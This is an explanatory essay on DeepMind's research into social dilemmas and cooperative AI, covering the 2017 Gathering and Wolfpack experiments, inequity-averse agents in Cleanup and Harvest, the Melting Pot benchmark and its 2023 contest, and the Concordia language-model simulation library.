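# DeepMind's Research on Social Dilemmas and the Origins of Cooperative AI

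## Social dilemmas and the 2017 experiments with learning agents

From 2017 a group at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, studied cooperation by letting artificial agents learn to play games in which private and common interests conflict. Game theorists call such situations social dilemmas. Joel Leibo, Edward Hughes and Thore Graepel were central to the group. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which Leibo and Graepel co-wrote, set out a research agenda on helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. How much that agenda owes to the experiments depends first on what they found.

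In a social dilemma, each party is drawn to act selfishly by the prospect of gain or the fear of being exploited, yet all do better if all cooperate. The best-known case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) describe it this way in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's public account of the work. The police hold two suspects apart and offer each the same deal. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two years. Each suspect serves less time by testifying, whatever the other does, but if both testify for this reason, each serves a year longer than if both had stayed silent.

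Game theorists write such a situation as a matrix game: two players choose at the same moment between two actions, cooperate and defect, and a table gives the payoffs for each combination. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, the paper behind DeepMind's announcement, use four letters for the payoffs. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector, and T the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator. In their Prisoner's Dilemma R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4. A matrix game is a social dilemma when it meets four conditions:

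1. R > P. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection (3 > 1).
2. R > S. Mutual cooperation beats being exploited (3 > 0).
3. 2R > T + S. Two steady cooperators do better than two players who take turns exploiting each other (6 > 4).
4. T > R, or P > S, or both. Each player has some reason to defect (4 > 3, and 1 > 0).

The two reasons to defect in the fourth condition are called greed and fear. Greed (T > R) means that a player does better by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating too. Fear (P > S) means that a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting as well. The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both motives, and two other classic games contain one each.

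| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | no | yes |

### Cooperation that agents have to learn

Leibo and colleagues objected that real social dilemmas seldom come down to a single choice between cooperating and defecting, as they do in a matrix game like the Prisoner's Dilemma. A fishing crew that spares the stock does so over a whole season, with only a partial view of the water and of what other boats are doing. Its cooperation lies in how it behaves throughout the season, and is a matter of degree. The crew also has to learn how to spare the stock, which may be harder or easier than learning to overfish. A matrix game leaves all of this out because it treats cooperation as a single action that each player already knows how to take.

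The DeepMind researchers used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it numerical reward. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing actions from what the agent observes. Several such agents interact in a Markov game, which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines as a set of states of the world, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once all players have acted, and a separate reward for each player. A matrix game is the special case with only one state.

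Each player's payoff is the expected sum of its rewards over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. In the 2017 experiments γ was normally 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counted about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

A sequential social dilemma is a two-player Markov game together with two separate sets of policies, one labelled cooperative and the other defecting. The long-run payoffs when these policies play each other must satisfy the four conditions from at least one starting state. R is what each player earns over the whole game when both follow cooperative policies, T is what a defecting policy earns against a cooperative one, and S and P are defined likewise. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on language models, still checks its games for fear and greed, using a version of the test for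 larger groups.

Leibo and colleagues estimated these payoffs by simulation, because they can't be read directly from the rules of a game with thousands of possible positions. They trained some agents in versions of the world that encourage restraint and others in versions that encourage selfishness, which produced a set of cooperators and a set of defectors. They then sampled agents from these sets to play whole episodes, pairing two cooperators, two defectors, or one of each. They entered the average reward from each pairing in the matching cell of a two-by-two table and kept sampling until the averages settled. The resulting empirical payoff matrix can be checked against the four conditions.

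Leibo and colleagues reported their matrices as points on a chart of greed against fear. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) followed the same procedure in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* and published the numbers. In one of their cases, two agents move on a five-by-five grid. Each earns 25 if they reach a stag together and 2 for reaching a plant, and an agent that meets the stag alone loses 1. Hunting counts as cooperation and foraging as defection. Over 5,000 episodes of one variant, the first player averaged 15.29 when both hunted (R), 0.49 when it hunted beside a forager (S), 2.02 when it foraged beside a hunter (T) and 1.98 when both foraged (P). The first three conditions hold easily. Greed is absent, because 2.02 is far below 15.29, and fear is present, because 1.98 is above 0.49, so the game reduces to a Stag Hunt. The hunters' average of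 15.29 is well below the 25 that the rules offer. An empirical matrix describes what a particular batch of trained agents achieves, including the effect of their mistakes, and a better-trained batch could produce different numbers.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues built two games on a grid and gave each agent a small deep Q-network, a neural network that estimated the long-run reward of each of eight possible moves. The agent usually took the move with the highest estimate, sometimes moved at random, and updated its estimates using stored records of its past experience. Each agent learned to maximize only its own reward and treated the other agent as part of the environment.

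In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each. A picked apple grows back after a set delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice disappears from the game for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while. The researchers varied how long apples took to regrow, which determines how scarce they are, and how long a hit player stayed out of the game. They trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting and measured aggression as the rate of firing while both players were in the game.

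The agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removals were long, and mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training, and when further training changed the rate of firing, it almost always raised it. Most of the settings that passed the test for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed motivates aggression in these settings because removing the rival leaves all the apples to the shooter. Fear also motivates it, because a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive players tend to take turns knocking each other out, so each gets some.

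In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there, because a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers. The researchers varied the size of the team bonus and the capture radius, and measured how many wolves were present at each capture. Bigger bonuses and wider radii produced more joint captures. The wolves learned two ways to capture the prey together. Sometimes they met first and then hunted, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other. The empirical payoff matrices included all three classic games, among them the Prisoner's Dilemma.

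Scarcity predictably led to more conflict, and bonuses for teamwork led to more teamwork. The result most important to the paper's argument came from changing the agents. Leibo and colleagues kept the environments the same and compared two sizes of neural network, treating size as a rough proxy for cognitive capacity. The larger networks defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack.

Their explanation is that aggression is the harder skill in Gathering and cooperation is the harder skill in Wolfpack. In Gathering, a peaceful apple-picker can nearly ignore the other player, but an aggressive one has to track and hit a moving target, so extra capacity goes into fighting. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter only has to follow the prey, but a pack hunter has to coordinate its movements with a partner's, so extra capacity goes into cooperation. This explanation fits both results, but it was proposed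 after them. The paper doesn't test it directly by measuring how long agents of each size take to learn each skill.

Two other changes to the agents each had a similar effect in both games. Agents with a higher discount factor, which gave more weight to the future, defected more. In Gathering, the likely reason is that firing takes time now, while its benefit, undisturbed picking, comes later. When apples were very abundant, even these patient agents had no reason to fire. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, patience usually helps cooperation, because a player who cares about the future has reason to fear retaliation. But the 2017 agents chose each move from what was in view at that moment and kept no record of who had fired first. They were probably incapable of ordinary retaliation, so patience only increased the weight they gave to the later benefits of aggression. A larger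 store of past experience reduced defection in both games. In Gathering it seems to have helped agents dodge the beam more than aim it, and in Wolfpack it gave them more practice at hunting together.

### Whether the added realism earns its keep

A grid world with neural networks is a much more complex model than a two-by-two table. Leibo and colleagues acknowledged that if sequential dilemmas led to the same conclusions as matrix games, the extra detail would be of little use, since Occam's razor favours the simpler of two models that explain the same thing. They answered this objection with their network-size result. Gathering and Wolfpack both contain Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, so a modeller using only the matrix would have to predict the same behaviour in both, yet changing the size of the agents' networks shifted behaviour in opposite directions in the two games.

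The reply is good but has a gap. Wolfpack produced Chicken and Stag Hunt matrices as well as Prisoner's Dilemmas, depending on the bonus and the radius, so the two games had similar payoffs over only part of the range. The paper did not match their payoffs before comparing network sizes, so a defender of matrix games could still attribute some of the contrast to payoffs.

REINS's *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (2017), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, called the contrast between the two results fairly obvious, since whether cooperation pays depends on the game. The outcome does depend on the game, but the matrix view defines a game by its payoffs, and the experiment raised the question of whether payoffs alone are enough to predict the outcome. The post also reverses the two results, saying that greater complexity produced cooperation in Gathering.

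Better evidence on that point came seven years later from Yasir and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, who made eight variants of their stag-hunting grid with identical rewards. The variants differed only in whether the agents started in fixed or random places, whether the stag did, and whether the stag walked towards the nearest agent or wandered at random. In five variants, the agents learned to hunt together much of the time. In the other three, all with a wandering stag, they settled on foraging and earned about 4 between them, whereas a successful joint hunt pays 50. Even in those three, agents that first practised in a version where plants were worth nothing kept hunting after the plants regained their value. The researchers computed empirical matrices only for these three variants, so the claim that all eight are the same matrix game rests on the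 shared rewards. Even so, this is a cleaner demonstration than the original, because the payoff rules stayed fixed while behaviour changed.

Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), including Leibo and Hughes, concede in *Collective cooperative intelligence* that simulations of this type are computationally demanding, highly random and hard to interpret, and they propose simplified equations of learning as a middle way. That seems about right. For a question about incentives alone, the table is enough and easier to check. The grid is worth the added difficulty when the answer may depend on how hard a behaviour is to learn, which a table can't represent.

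Capacity still does not reliably predict cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and finds that the company behind a model explains more of the variation than the model's size or reasoning ability. The 2017 explanation, based on how difficult a strategy is to execute, can hardly apply to these results, because a language model in a Prisoner's Dilemma only has to name its choice. The differences presumably come from how each company trains its models.

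### Limits of the 2017 design

The experiments had two players each, and the formal definition covers only two players with identical payoffs. Assuming identical payoffs is more restrictive than it looks. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. All four conditions hold for each prisoner, yet the one with the conviction serves five years after betraying a silent partner, while the other serves three after being betrayed. They rewrote the definition so that each player has its own R, P, S and T.

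Leibo and colleagues also chose where to draw the line between cooperators and defectors. Aggression comes in degrees, so they had to pick cut-off values, and their formal definition leaves policies in the middle unclassified. In practice they sorted agents by training conditions. Agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals were Gathering's cooperators, and those trained with scarce apples and long removals were its defectors. A "cooperator" in this sense may simply never have learned to fight. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues, including Leibo, avoid a hand-set cut-off. They count agents as fully cooperative when the group earns as much as agents trained on the total reward of all players. This is less arbitrary, but it relies on the comparison group having learned well, and they note that training on a shared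 reward can produce lazy agents.

Each agent in the 2017 experiments treated its partner as part of the environment and did not reason about what the partner was learning, which Leibo and colleagues described as a form of bounded rationality. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), published by a team at Google in February 2026, helped clarify how much this matters. It tested agents that could use the whole history of a match in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting against each other. Agents that spent half their matches against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without being told whom they faced, ended up cooperating, although each still pursued only its own reward. The conflict between selfish learners may therefore depend considerably on whom they train with. However,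 this evidence comes from a repeated matrix game and may not carry over to Gathering.

Researchers still use Gathering, now with much stronger players. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs to play a ten-player version, and the best of these collected about six times as many apples per step as a simple learning agent. Some of the programs divided the map into territories and never fired a shot. But all ten players ran the same program, and the model wrote it to raise their average reward, which largely removed the conflict of interest that defines the game. The lack of shooting in those runs is therefore weak evidence of how selfish players of equal skill would behave.

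The 2017 paper was descriptive. Leibo and colleagues asked what happens socially when every agent follows a given learning rule, not what an agent ought to do. They wrote that their model covers at most the part of human cooperation that arises from habit. DeepMind's announcement went further. It likened the agents to "homo economicus", the perfectly rational actor of economics, and expressed hope that such models would help people understand and control economies, traffic and the environment. The paper supports the cautious reading, since its agents acted from habit, had small networks and limited views, and were not designed to take account of how the other player fared.

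## Experiments with fair-minded agents and with unfamiliar partners

The agents in the 2017 experiments learned only from their own rewards, so it remained unclear whether concern for others would have changed the outcome. In 2018, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues gave agents a dislike of unequal outcomes and trained them in groups of five (*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*). The idea came from behavioural economics, where experiments suggest that many people share this dislike. In an intertemporal dilemma, selfish behaviour benefits the individual immediately, while the harm to the group builds up later.

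### Cleanup and Harvest

A two-by-two table has no room for five players, so Hughes and colleagues used a Schelling diagram, which takes its name from the economist Thomas Schelling. It shows the choice facing one player when a given number of the others cooperate. Let C(k) be what that player earns by cooperating when k others cooperate, and D(k) what the player earns by defecting. The diagram plots both against k. With N players, a game is a sequential social dilemma when it meets three conditions:

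1. C(N − 1) > D(0). Everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect.
2. C(N − 1) > C(0). Cooperating along with everyone else beats being the only cooperator.
3. D(k) > C(k) when k is small (fear), when k is large (greed), or both.

With two players, C(1), C(0), D(1) and D(0) are the matrix game's payoffs R, S, T and P. The definition no longer requires that steady cooperation give higher payoffs than taking turns exploiting each other.

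Cleanup is a public goods problem in which someone has to give up reward to maintain a resource that everyone shares. Agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat in a field. Waste keeps accumulating in a separate body of water, and apples grow only while that water is clean enough. Each episode starts with slightly too much waste for any apples to grow. An agent earns nothing while it is away from the field cleaning, and the others eat the apples that result.

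Harvest is a commons problem, in which each player is tempted to deplete a resource that already exists. The chance that an apple regrows at each step depends on how many apples remain within two squares of its spot: 5 per cent with three or more, 2 per cent with two, 0.5 per cent with one and zero with none. A patch that the agents strip bare therefore never recovers.

Marco Janssen and colleagues used this kind of regrowth in laboratory experiments with people in 2010, and Julien Perolat, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind adapted it for learning agents in 2017. Selfish agents stripped an open field of its apples, as Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) recount in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Agents that got inside a walled area learned to shoot intruders in the entrance corridor. They then harvested with restraint, because they could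 count on eating the apples that grew back. Hughes and colleagues wanted cooperation without walls and changed the beam. In their games, it fines the target 50 points instead of removing it, and the agent that fires loses 1 point.

To draw the diagrams, the researchers produced cooperators and defectors by altering the game environments. In Harvest they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small reward for the group's success. Both games passed the test. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) later drew their own diagrams in *SocialJax*, a faster reimplementation of nine such games. In their version of Cleanup, the dilemma comes from greed: apples need at least three cleaners, and once enough others are cleaning, an agent does better by staying in the field. In their open-field Harvest, it comes from fear.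 An agent does better by showing restraint if all the others do, but a single defector that eats the last apple in each patch can ruin the harvest for the rest.

### Guilt and envy as rewards

Hughes and colleagues started from a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. If player i receives rᵢ, that player's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

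where each sum runs over all the other players j. The α term is a penalty for having less than others (disadvantageous inequity aversion, or loosely "envy"). The β term is a penalty for having more (advantageous inequity aversion, or "guilt").

The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose an agent with both penalties gets 10 while the other four get 4 each. Its guilt penalty is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, which reduces its utility to 9.7. If it gets 4 while the others get 10, its envy penalty is 5 × 6 = 30 and its utility is −26. Fehr and Schmidt argued that people mind being behind more than being ahead, but the evidence is mixed, and none of it supports a ratio of 100 to 1.

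The formula needs one change before it works in a game with many steps. Two agents that eat equally often will rarely eat at the same moment, and a comparison at each step would find inequality everywhere. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared fading running totals:

eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a further setting that controls how fast old rewards fade. At each step the agent receives its actual reward minus the envy and guilt computed from these totals, which every agent can see for every player. (The guilt term in the paper contains a misprint: it subtracts eⱼ from eⱼ, where the original formula calls for eᵢ − eⱼ.)

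The running totals also help explain how a guilt weight as small as 0.05 can matter. If γλ = 0.95, for example, and one agent eats an apple while the others eat nothing, its lead is 1, then 0.95, then 0.9025 and so on, which adds up to 20. The guilt over that one apple adds up to 0.05 × 20 = 1, enough to cancel the reward for eating it. The paper's theoretical argument for guilt is based on payoffs at a single moment and works only if the weight is above 1, so this accumulation probably accounts for much of guilt's effect in the experiments.

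Ordinary selfish agents failed in both games. The experiments tested the two penalties separately, and each succeeded in a different game. Five guilty agents solved Cleanup. Two of them did most of the cleaning, and the group earned a large return without losing much to fines. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement. Hughes and colleagues explain that agents in Cleanup can reduce their guilt most quickly by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples for others. In Harvest, guilt depends on who happens to be near which apples, so it is a poor signal of when to hold back from harvesting.

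Envious agents didn't help in Cleanup, where fining an idle agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to preserve the apples, because it fined agents that overharvested and they learned to hold back. But the fines destroyed a large part of the group's gains. Human groups show similar waste in laboratory games with costly punishment.

In the most informative test, the researchers delayed the guilt or envy signal without changing anything else, and its benefit disappeared. They argue that learning agents struggle to connect a selfish act with damage that appears much later, and that inequality gives an early warning because the selfish agent pulls ahead immediately. This is better evidence than the 2017 paper had for its explanation of network size, because the researchers changed the supposed cause directly. It also means that concern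 for others helped partly because the signal came at the right moment, so a penalty with the same timing but no connection to fairness might have helped too.

### Why not reward the group?

A simpler way to build in concern for others is to train every agent on the group's total reward. Hughes and colleagues gave several reasons against this. It skips the question of how individuals come to act for the group. It also makes learning harder, because an agent is rewarded for what others did and may learn to be lazy, a problem that worsens as the group grows. Agents that always share rewards with their partners may adapt too closely to those partners. In real settings, privacy, for instance, may prevent anyone from seeing everyone's reward.

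The last objection applies to their own method too, because an inequity-averse agent has to see every other player's rewards. They also conceded that guilty agents are "quite exploitable". Guilt worked in Cleanup only when the whole group had it, because a selfish member could eat the apples while the guilty ones cleaned.

### How far the agents resemble people

Hughes and colleagues wanted to learn which individual tendencies help human groups cooperate, and to build agents that share them. To check whether their agents did, they made small games modelled on the Dictator game, in which a person decides how much of a sum to give to an anonymous stranger. Most people give between 10 and 50 per cent, whereas a purely selfish person would give nothing. In one of the new games, an agent could press a button that sent all its uneaten apples to the other player. Selfish agents didn't press it,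 while guilty agents often did, although this could only reduce their own supply. In another game, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, even though they gained nothing by it.

The resemblance is real but partly built in, because economists already used the Fehr-Schmidt formula to explain this kind of human behaviour. The grid-world experiments show that this preference is enough for simple learners to sustain cooperation, even when the harm from selfishness is delayed. They do not establish whether people cooperate for the same reason. The researchers chose α and β by searching for the values that worked best, not by measuring people's preferences, and they did not compare the agents' play in Cleanup or Harvest with human play. People facing a dirty river can also argue, make promises and appeal to existing rules, while these agents could only move, clean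 and fine.

### Melting Pot and the problem of strangers

The agents in Cleanup and Harvest were all scored with the same partners they had trained with. Agents trained this way can do well by adapting to one another's habits, then fail with anyone new. DeepMind (2021) released Melting Pot to test for this and presented it as the first systematic benchmark of how well agents deal with unfamiliar partners.

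Melting Pot tests agents in scenarios, each of which combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the world and its rules, such as the river and orchard of Clean Up, Melting Pot's seven-player version of Cleanup. The agents being tested, called the focal population, may practise in the substrate without limit. The background population consists of agents they have never met, and scenarios are used only for testing. The score is the average reward of the focal agents only.

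In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority. One Clean Up scenario puts four of them with three strangers that eat and never clean. In visitor mode, they are the minority. For example, three focal agents may join four strangers that do nearly all the cleaning, in which case eating brings them more reward than cleaning. Universalization mode has no strangers, and copies of a single agent fill every place. It tests what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent. This reveals when a group relies on a fixed division of labour, because nobody cleans if the copied agent always left the cleaning to a partner.

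The researchers trained many of the unfamiliar partners by rewarding them for particular behaviours. They made others by scripting combinations of these behaviours, such as an agent that cleans only while another player is cleaning. This made new tests easy to produce. But the partners still reflect the designers' ideas of how a stranger might behave, so a good score is limited evidence of how well an agent would play with people.

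The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, for two to sixteen players. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms: A3C, a standard method also used in the 2018 study; V-MPO, then among the best for single-player tasks; and OPRE, a method for multi-agent games. Except in purely competitive games, they also trained a prosocial version of each, which learned from the group's average reward. Every agent trained for a billion steps.

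Prosocial agents did worse overall than selfish ones. The V-MPO scores show that this can happen even in games where sharing rewards had worked well in training.

| Game and partners | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, all familiar | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Clean Up, three of seven never clean | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Open Harvest, all familiar | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Open Harvest, two of sixteen are aggressive strangers | 16.2 | 24.5 |
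| Open Harvest, six of sixteen are aggressive strangers | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, all familiar | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, two of eight defect | 7.0 | 6.2 |

The prosocial agents had met only cooperative partners in training and had never needed to protect themselves. In Harvest, their advantage shrank with two aggressive strangers and vanished with six. The selfish agents had less to lose, because in Harvest with only familiar partners they scored about half as much as agents that moved at random (30.0), presumably because random players are too clumsy to strip the trees. In Clean Up, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play. Leibo and colleagues concluded that a successful agent would have to balance selfishness and concern for others according to the situation.

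Exploitation explains only part of the prosocial agents' poor overall result. In some games that needed close teamwork, they never learned the task properly, which fits the warning about laziness. They were also at a disadvantage because the score counts only what the focal agents earn and gives no credit for benefiting strangers. In the scenarios where the researchers checked, background players earned more on average beside prosocial agents than beside selfish ones. Someone choosing an agent to release among the public might care more about those players' earnings than about the main score.

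Melting Pot did not include the guilty and envious agents from 2018. It is reasonable to guess that they would also do worse with unfamiliar partners, given how guilty agents did in mixed groups, but an envious agent that fines overharvesters might do better.

In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. They added roles, so that players in the same game could have different abilities or interests, and trained each algorithm three times on each substrate instead of once. An open contest in 2023 took its games from the suite.

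A3C had come last in the earlier results, but its successor came first in the new ones, ahead of V-MPO and OPRE, probably because the researchers had given it a component that keeps large and small rewards on a common scale. A ranking that depends on such a detail is weak evidence of which approach to cooperation is best. The broader finding held. Prosocial agents again did worse overall, but were again the only ones to beat random play in Clean Up. This time they also did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and two versions of Harvest, so their earlier weakness in those games may have been due to the first set of tests.

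Agapiou and colleagues warned that the normalized scores can mislead. The scores run from 0 for the worst agent, often a random player, to 1 for the best, often an agent trained directly on the test. In a game called Coins, the random player did so badly that every trained agent looked good, though none had learned to cooperate. The researchers called the benchmark "far from a solved problem".

### Partial concern and newer tests

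Melting Pot compared agents rewarded only for their own points with agents rewarded equally for everyone's. Guo and colleagues tested weightings between these two. Their software trains agents at least 50 times faster than Melting Pot on the same machine, which makes it practical to try many settings. In one set of experiments, each agent kept part of its reward and divided the rest equally among the others. The ratio in the table is the value to an agent of a point earned by another agent, divided by the value of a point it earns itself.

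| Ratio | Return in Clean Up | Return in open Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 283 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 393 |
| 1 (fully shared) | 970 | 420 |

In Clean Up, agents that valued others' rewards at half their own (a ratio of 0.5) earned almost twice as much as agents with fully shared rewards. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward helps an agent see which of its own actions paid off. Results at ratios of 0.5 and 0.75 varied too much between runs to locate the peak exactly. Harvest had no such peak, and a ratio of 0.25 achieved almost nothing there. The best ratio appears to depend on the game, even among familiar partners.

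The results also depended on what kind of concern agents had for others. Guo and colleagues also trained agents to aim for a chosen balance between their own reward and the average reward of the others. Agents that aimed for equality, the nearest thing in the study to inequity aversion, earned about 51 in Clean Up, against 1,411 for agents that put others first. In open Harvest they earned less than the individualists. Equality is a flawed goal because a group in which everyone has nothing is perfectly equal. These results suggest that the success of guilt and envy in the 2018 study depended on the details. They don't overturn that study's result, because the formula was different and the researchers had tuned the strength of the preference for the altruists.

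*SocialJax* scores agents with the partners they trained with. *Molten Pot*, a 2026 benchmark, again tests agents with unfamiliar partners, but makes the task harder by requiring them to learn from recordings of play, without practising in the game. It provides about a terabyte of recordings from five Melting Pot substrates and 47 scenarios. Its tests begin with a fixed set of partners, then mix partners of many kinds without identifying them, and finally introduce social situations that are absent from the recordings. All four standard algorithms it tested had clear limitations. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026), a seminar at which Claude Formanek of the University of Cape Town presented the work, described a "social robustness gap", in which algorithms that earn high returns often fail when partners change roles or demand more cooperation before they reciprocate.

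Language models bring far more general knowledge to these games, but they still struggle with the dilemmas. *OpenSocialJax* tested eight of them in versions of Clean Up and Harvest with hidden rules, such as which pair of tools removes which kind of waste. Teams of five copies of the same model played five rounds on the same map. The agents could keep notes between rounds but could not talk to each other. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest in both games. Learning the rules did not reliably sustain cooperation, though. Fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning, and every team eventually used up the apples in Harvest. The strongest model described the dilemma explicitly in its notes and still depleted the resource or let others exploit it. When five different models played together, one cooperative agent kept the water clean at the expense of its own score, but it could not preserve the apples in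 Harvest, where one player's restraint only leaves more for the others to take.

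## Open contests and the move to language-model agents

DeepMind's researchers designed the Melting Pot tests and trained the agents tested on them. In 2023, an open contest let outside teams try the tests, and prize money gave them a reason to look for weak points. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

The organisers, including Leibo, wanted to measure cooperative intelligence. They defined it as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across a wide range of environments and partners. They adapted Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, which covers goals and environments, by adding social welfare and partners.

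### The 2023 Melting Pot contest

The contest used four substrates. The first was Clean Up, with seven players. The second was an arena version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which eight players walk about and play one another in pairs. In the third, Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players do best if they all plant the same colour of berry, but they disagree about which. In the fourth, Territory: Rooms, nine players claim walls by firing a beam at them, earn reward from the walls they hold, and can eliminate one another for the rest of the game.

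Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios. The organisers then scored entries from 23 teams on 51 hidden scenarios, and eight teams beat the best agent that DeepMind had already tested. In an earlier ten-day practice round, teams had seen their scores on 12 of the 51 hidden scenarios and had time to adjust.

The winning entry followed hand-written rules and used no learning. Its programmers wrote separate rules for each substrate and refined them after watching the results. At the start of Territory, each of their agents turned around and fired its beam in a fixed pattern, so any neighbour that didn't do the same had to be a stranger. The agents then hunted strangers, attacking in the short delay before a stranger could fire again.

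Background agents often earned little when they played alongside the high-scoring teams. In one Territory game that the organisers describe, two focal agents worked together to kill the only background agent and then shared the territory. In a milder case, from a Clean Up scenario where the background agents clean if someone else does, the focal agents lined up to recognise one another, and one began cleaning. Once the background agents had joined in, the focal agents left to eat apples.

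This worked because of the scoring rule. Trivedi and colleagues defined social welfare as the total reward of all players, but they used it only to choose scenarios in which an agent could do well while promoting welfare. They scored each team on the average reward of its own agents, so a team might score even higher by not cooperating. Suppose two focal agents and a stranger each earn 10. If the focal agents kill the stranger and then earn 14 each, their score rises from 10 to 14 while total reward falls from 30 to 28.

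Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons:

1. Hand-coded agents exploited the scoring rule more than learned ones. The organisers had assumed that learning agents would not treat focal and background players differently, and had not planned for programmers who would.
2. Ranking teams separately on each substrate would have stopped them from winning by excelling in only a few, as the top two did. The final scenarios may also have been too similar to the public ones.
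3. Several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial play better than a single score.

The first lesson separates code from learning too sharply. Another of the top six teams trained neural networks but added strategies it had devised itself. Its agents also opened Territory with a recognisable routine, and the team thought that players there should be "extremely aggressive". Both entries were designed with the scoring rule in mind. The contest therefore gives good evidence of the test's weak points, but weaker evidence that the winners were cooperatively intelligent, because the definition of cooperative intelligence includes the welfare that the score left out.

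### How Concordia works

The next contest replaced grid worlds with conversation. It ran on Concordia, a software library built around large language models, which Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues introduced in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023). Concordia's design comes from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which players say what their characters try to do and a game master decides what happens.

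Suppose Alice and Bob fish for lobster in the same bay, and Alice has promised Bob not to fish there this week. One step of the simulation might run as follows.

1. Alice receives an observation in plain English: "Lobster prices have doubled." It goes into her long-term memory, which is a store of such sentences.
2. Her components update. Each component is a module that keeps a short statement about one aspect of her life. One retrieves the promise from memory, another describes her character, and a third, written in ordinary code, counts her traps: six.
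3. The program joins these statements into a prompt and asks the language model what Alice does next. It answers: "Alice hauls up ten traps in the bay."
4. The game master, which also uses a language model, compares this attempt with the state of the world. Alice has only six traps, so it records the event as "Alice hauled up six traps" and reduces the stock of lobster.
5. The game master sends out new observations. Alice learns the size of her catch. Bob, who is within sight, learns that she was fishing. Carol, at home, learns nothing.

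In the paper's notation, the agent's action is a sample aₜ ~ p(· | fᵃ(zₜ)), where p is the language model, zₜ is the set of component statements and fᵃ is the rule that turns them into a prompt. The game master samples an event in the same way, from its own components and the attempted action. It also tracks and checks "grounded variables", which are quantities that matter to an experiment, such as money or lobster stocks.

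Unlike the agents in Gathering and Cleanup, these agents have no reward to maximize and don't learn by trial and error. The standard design has the model answer three questions, which Vezhnevets and colleagues took from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? An agent's behaviour changes when the text in its memory changes.

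### What language adds and what it costs

Unlike the agents in Cleanup, Concordia agents can bargain, make promises, complain about broken ones, and propose a rule for sharing the river, so researchers can study whether a group will invent rules to govern a shared resource. Researchers also don't need to specify every payoff in advance, as they would in a matrix game, which helps when nobody knows exactly how people's choices combine.

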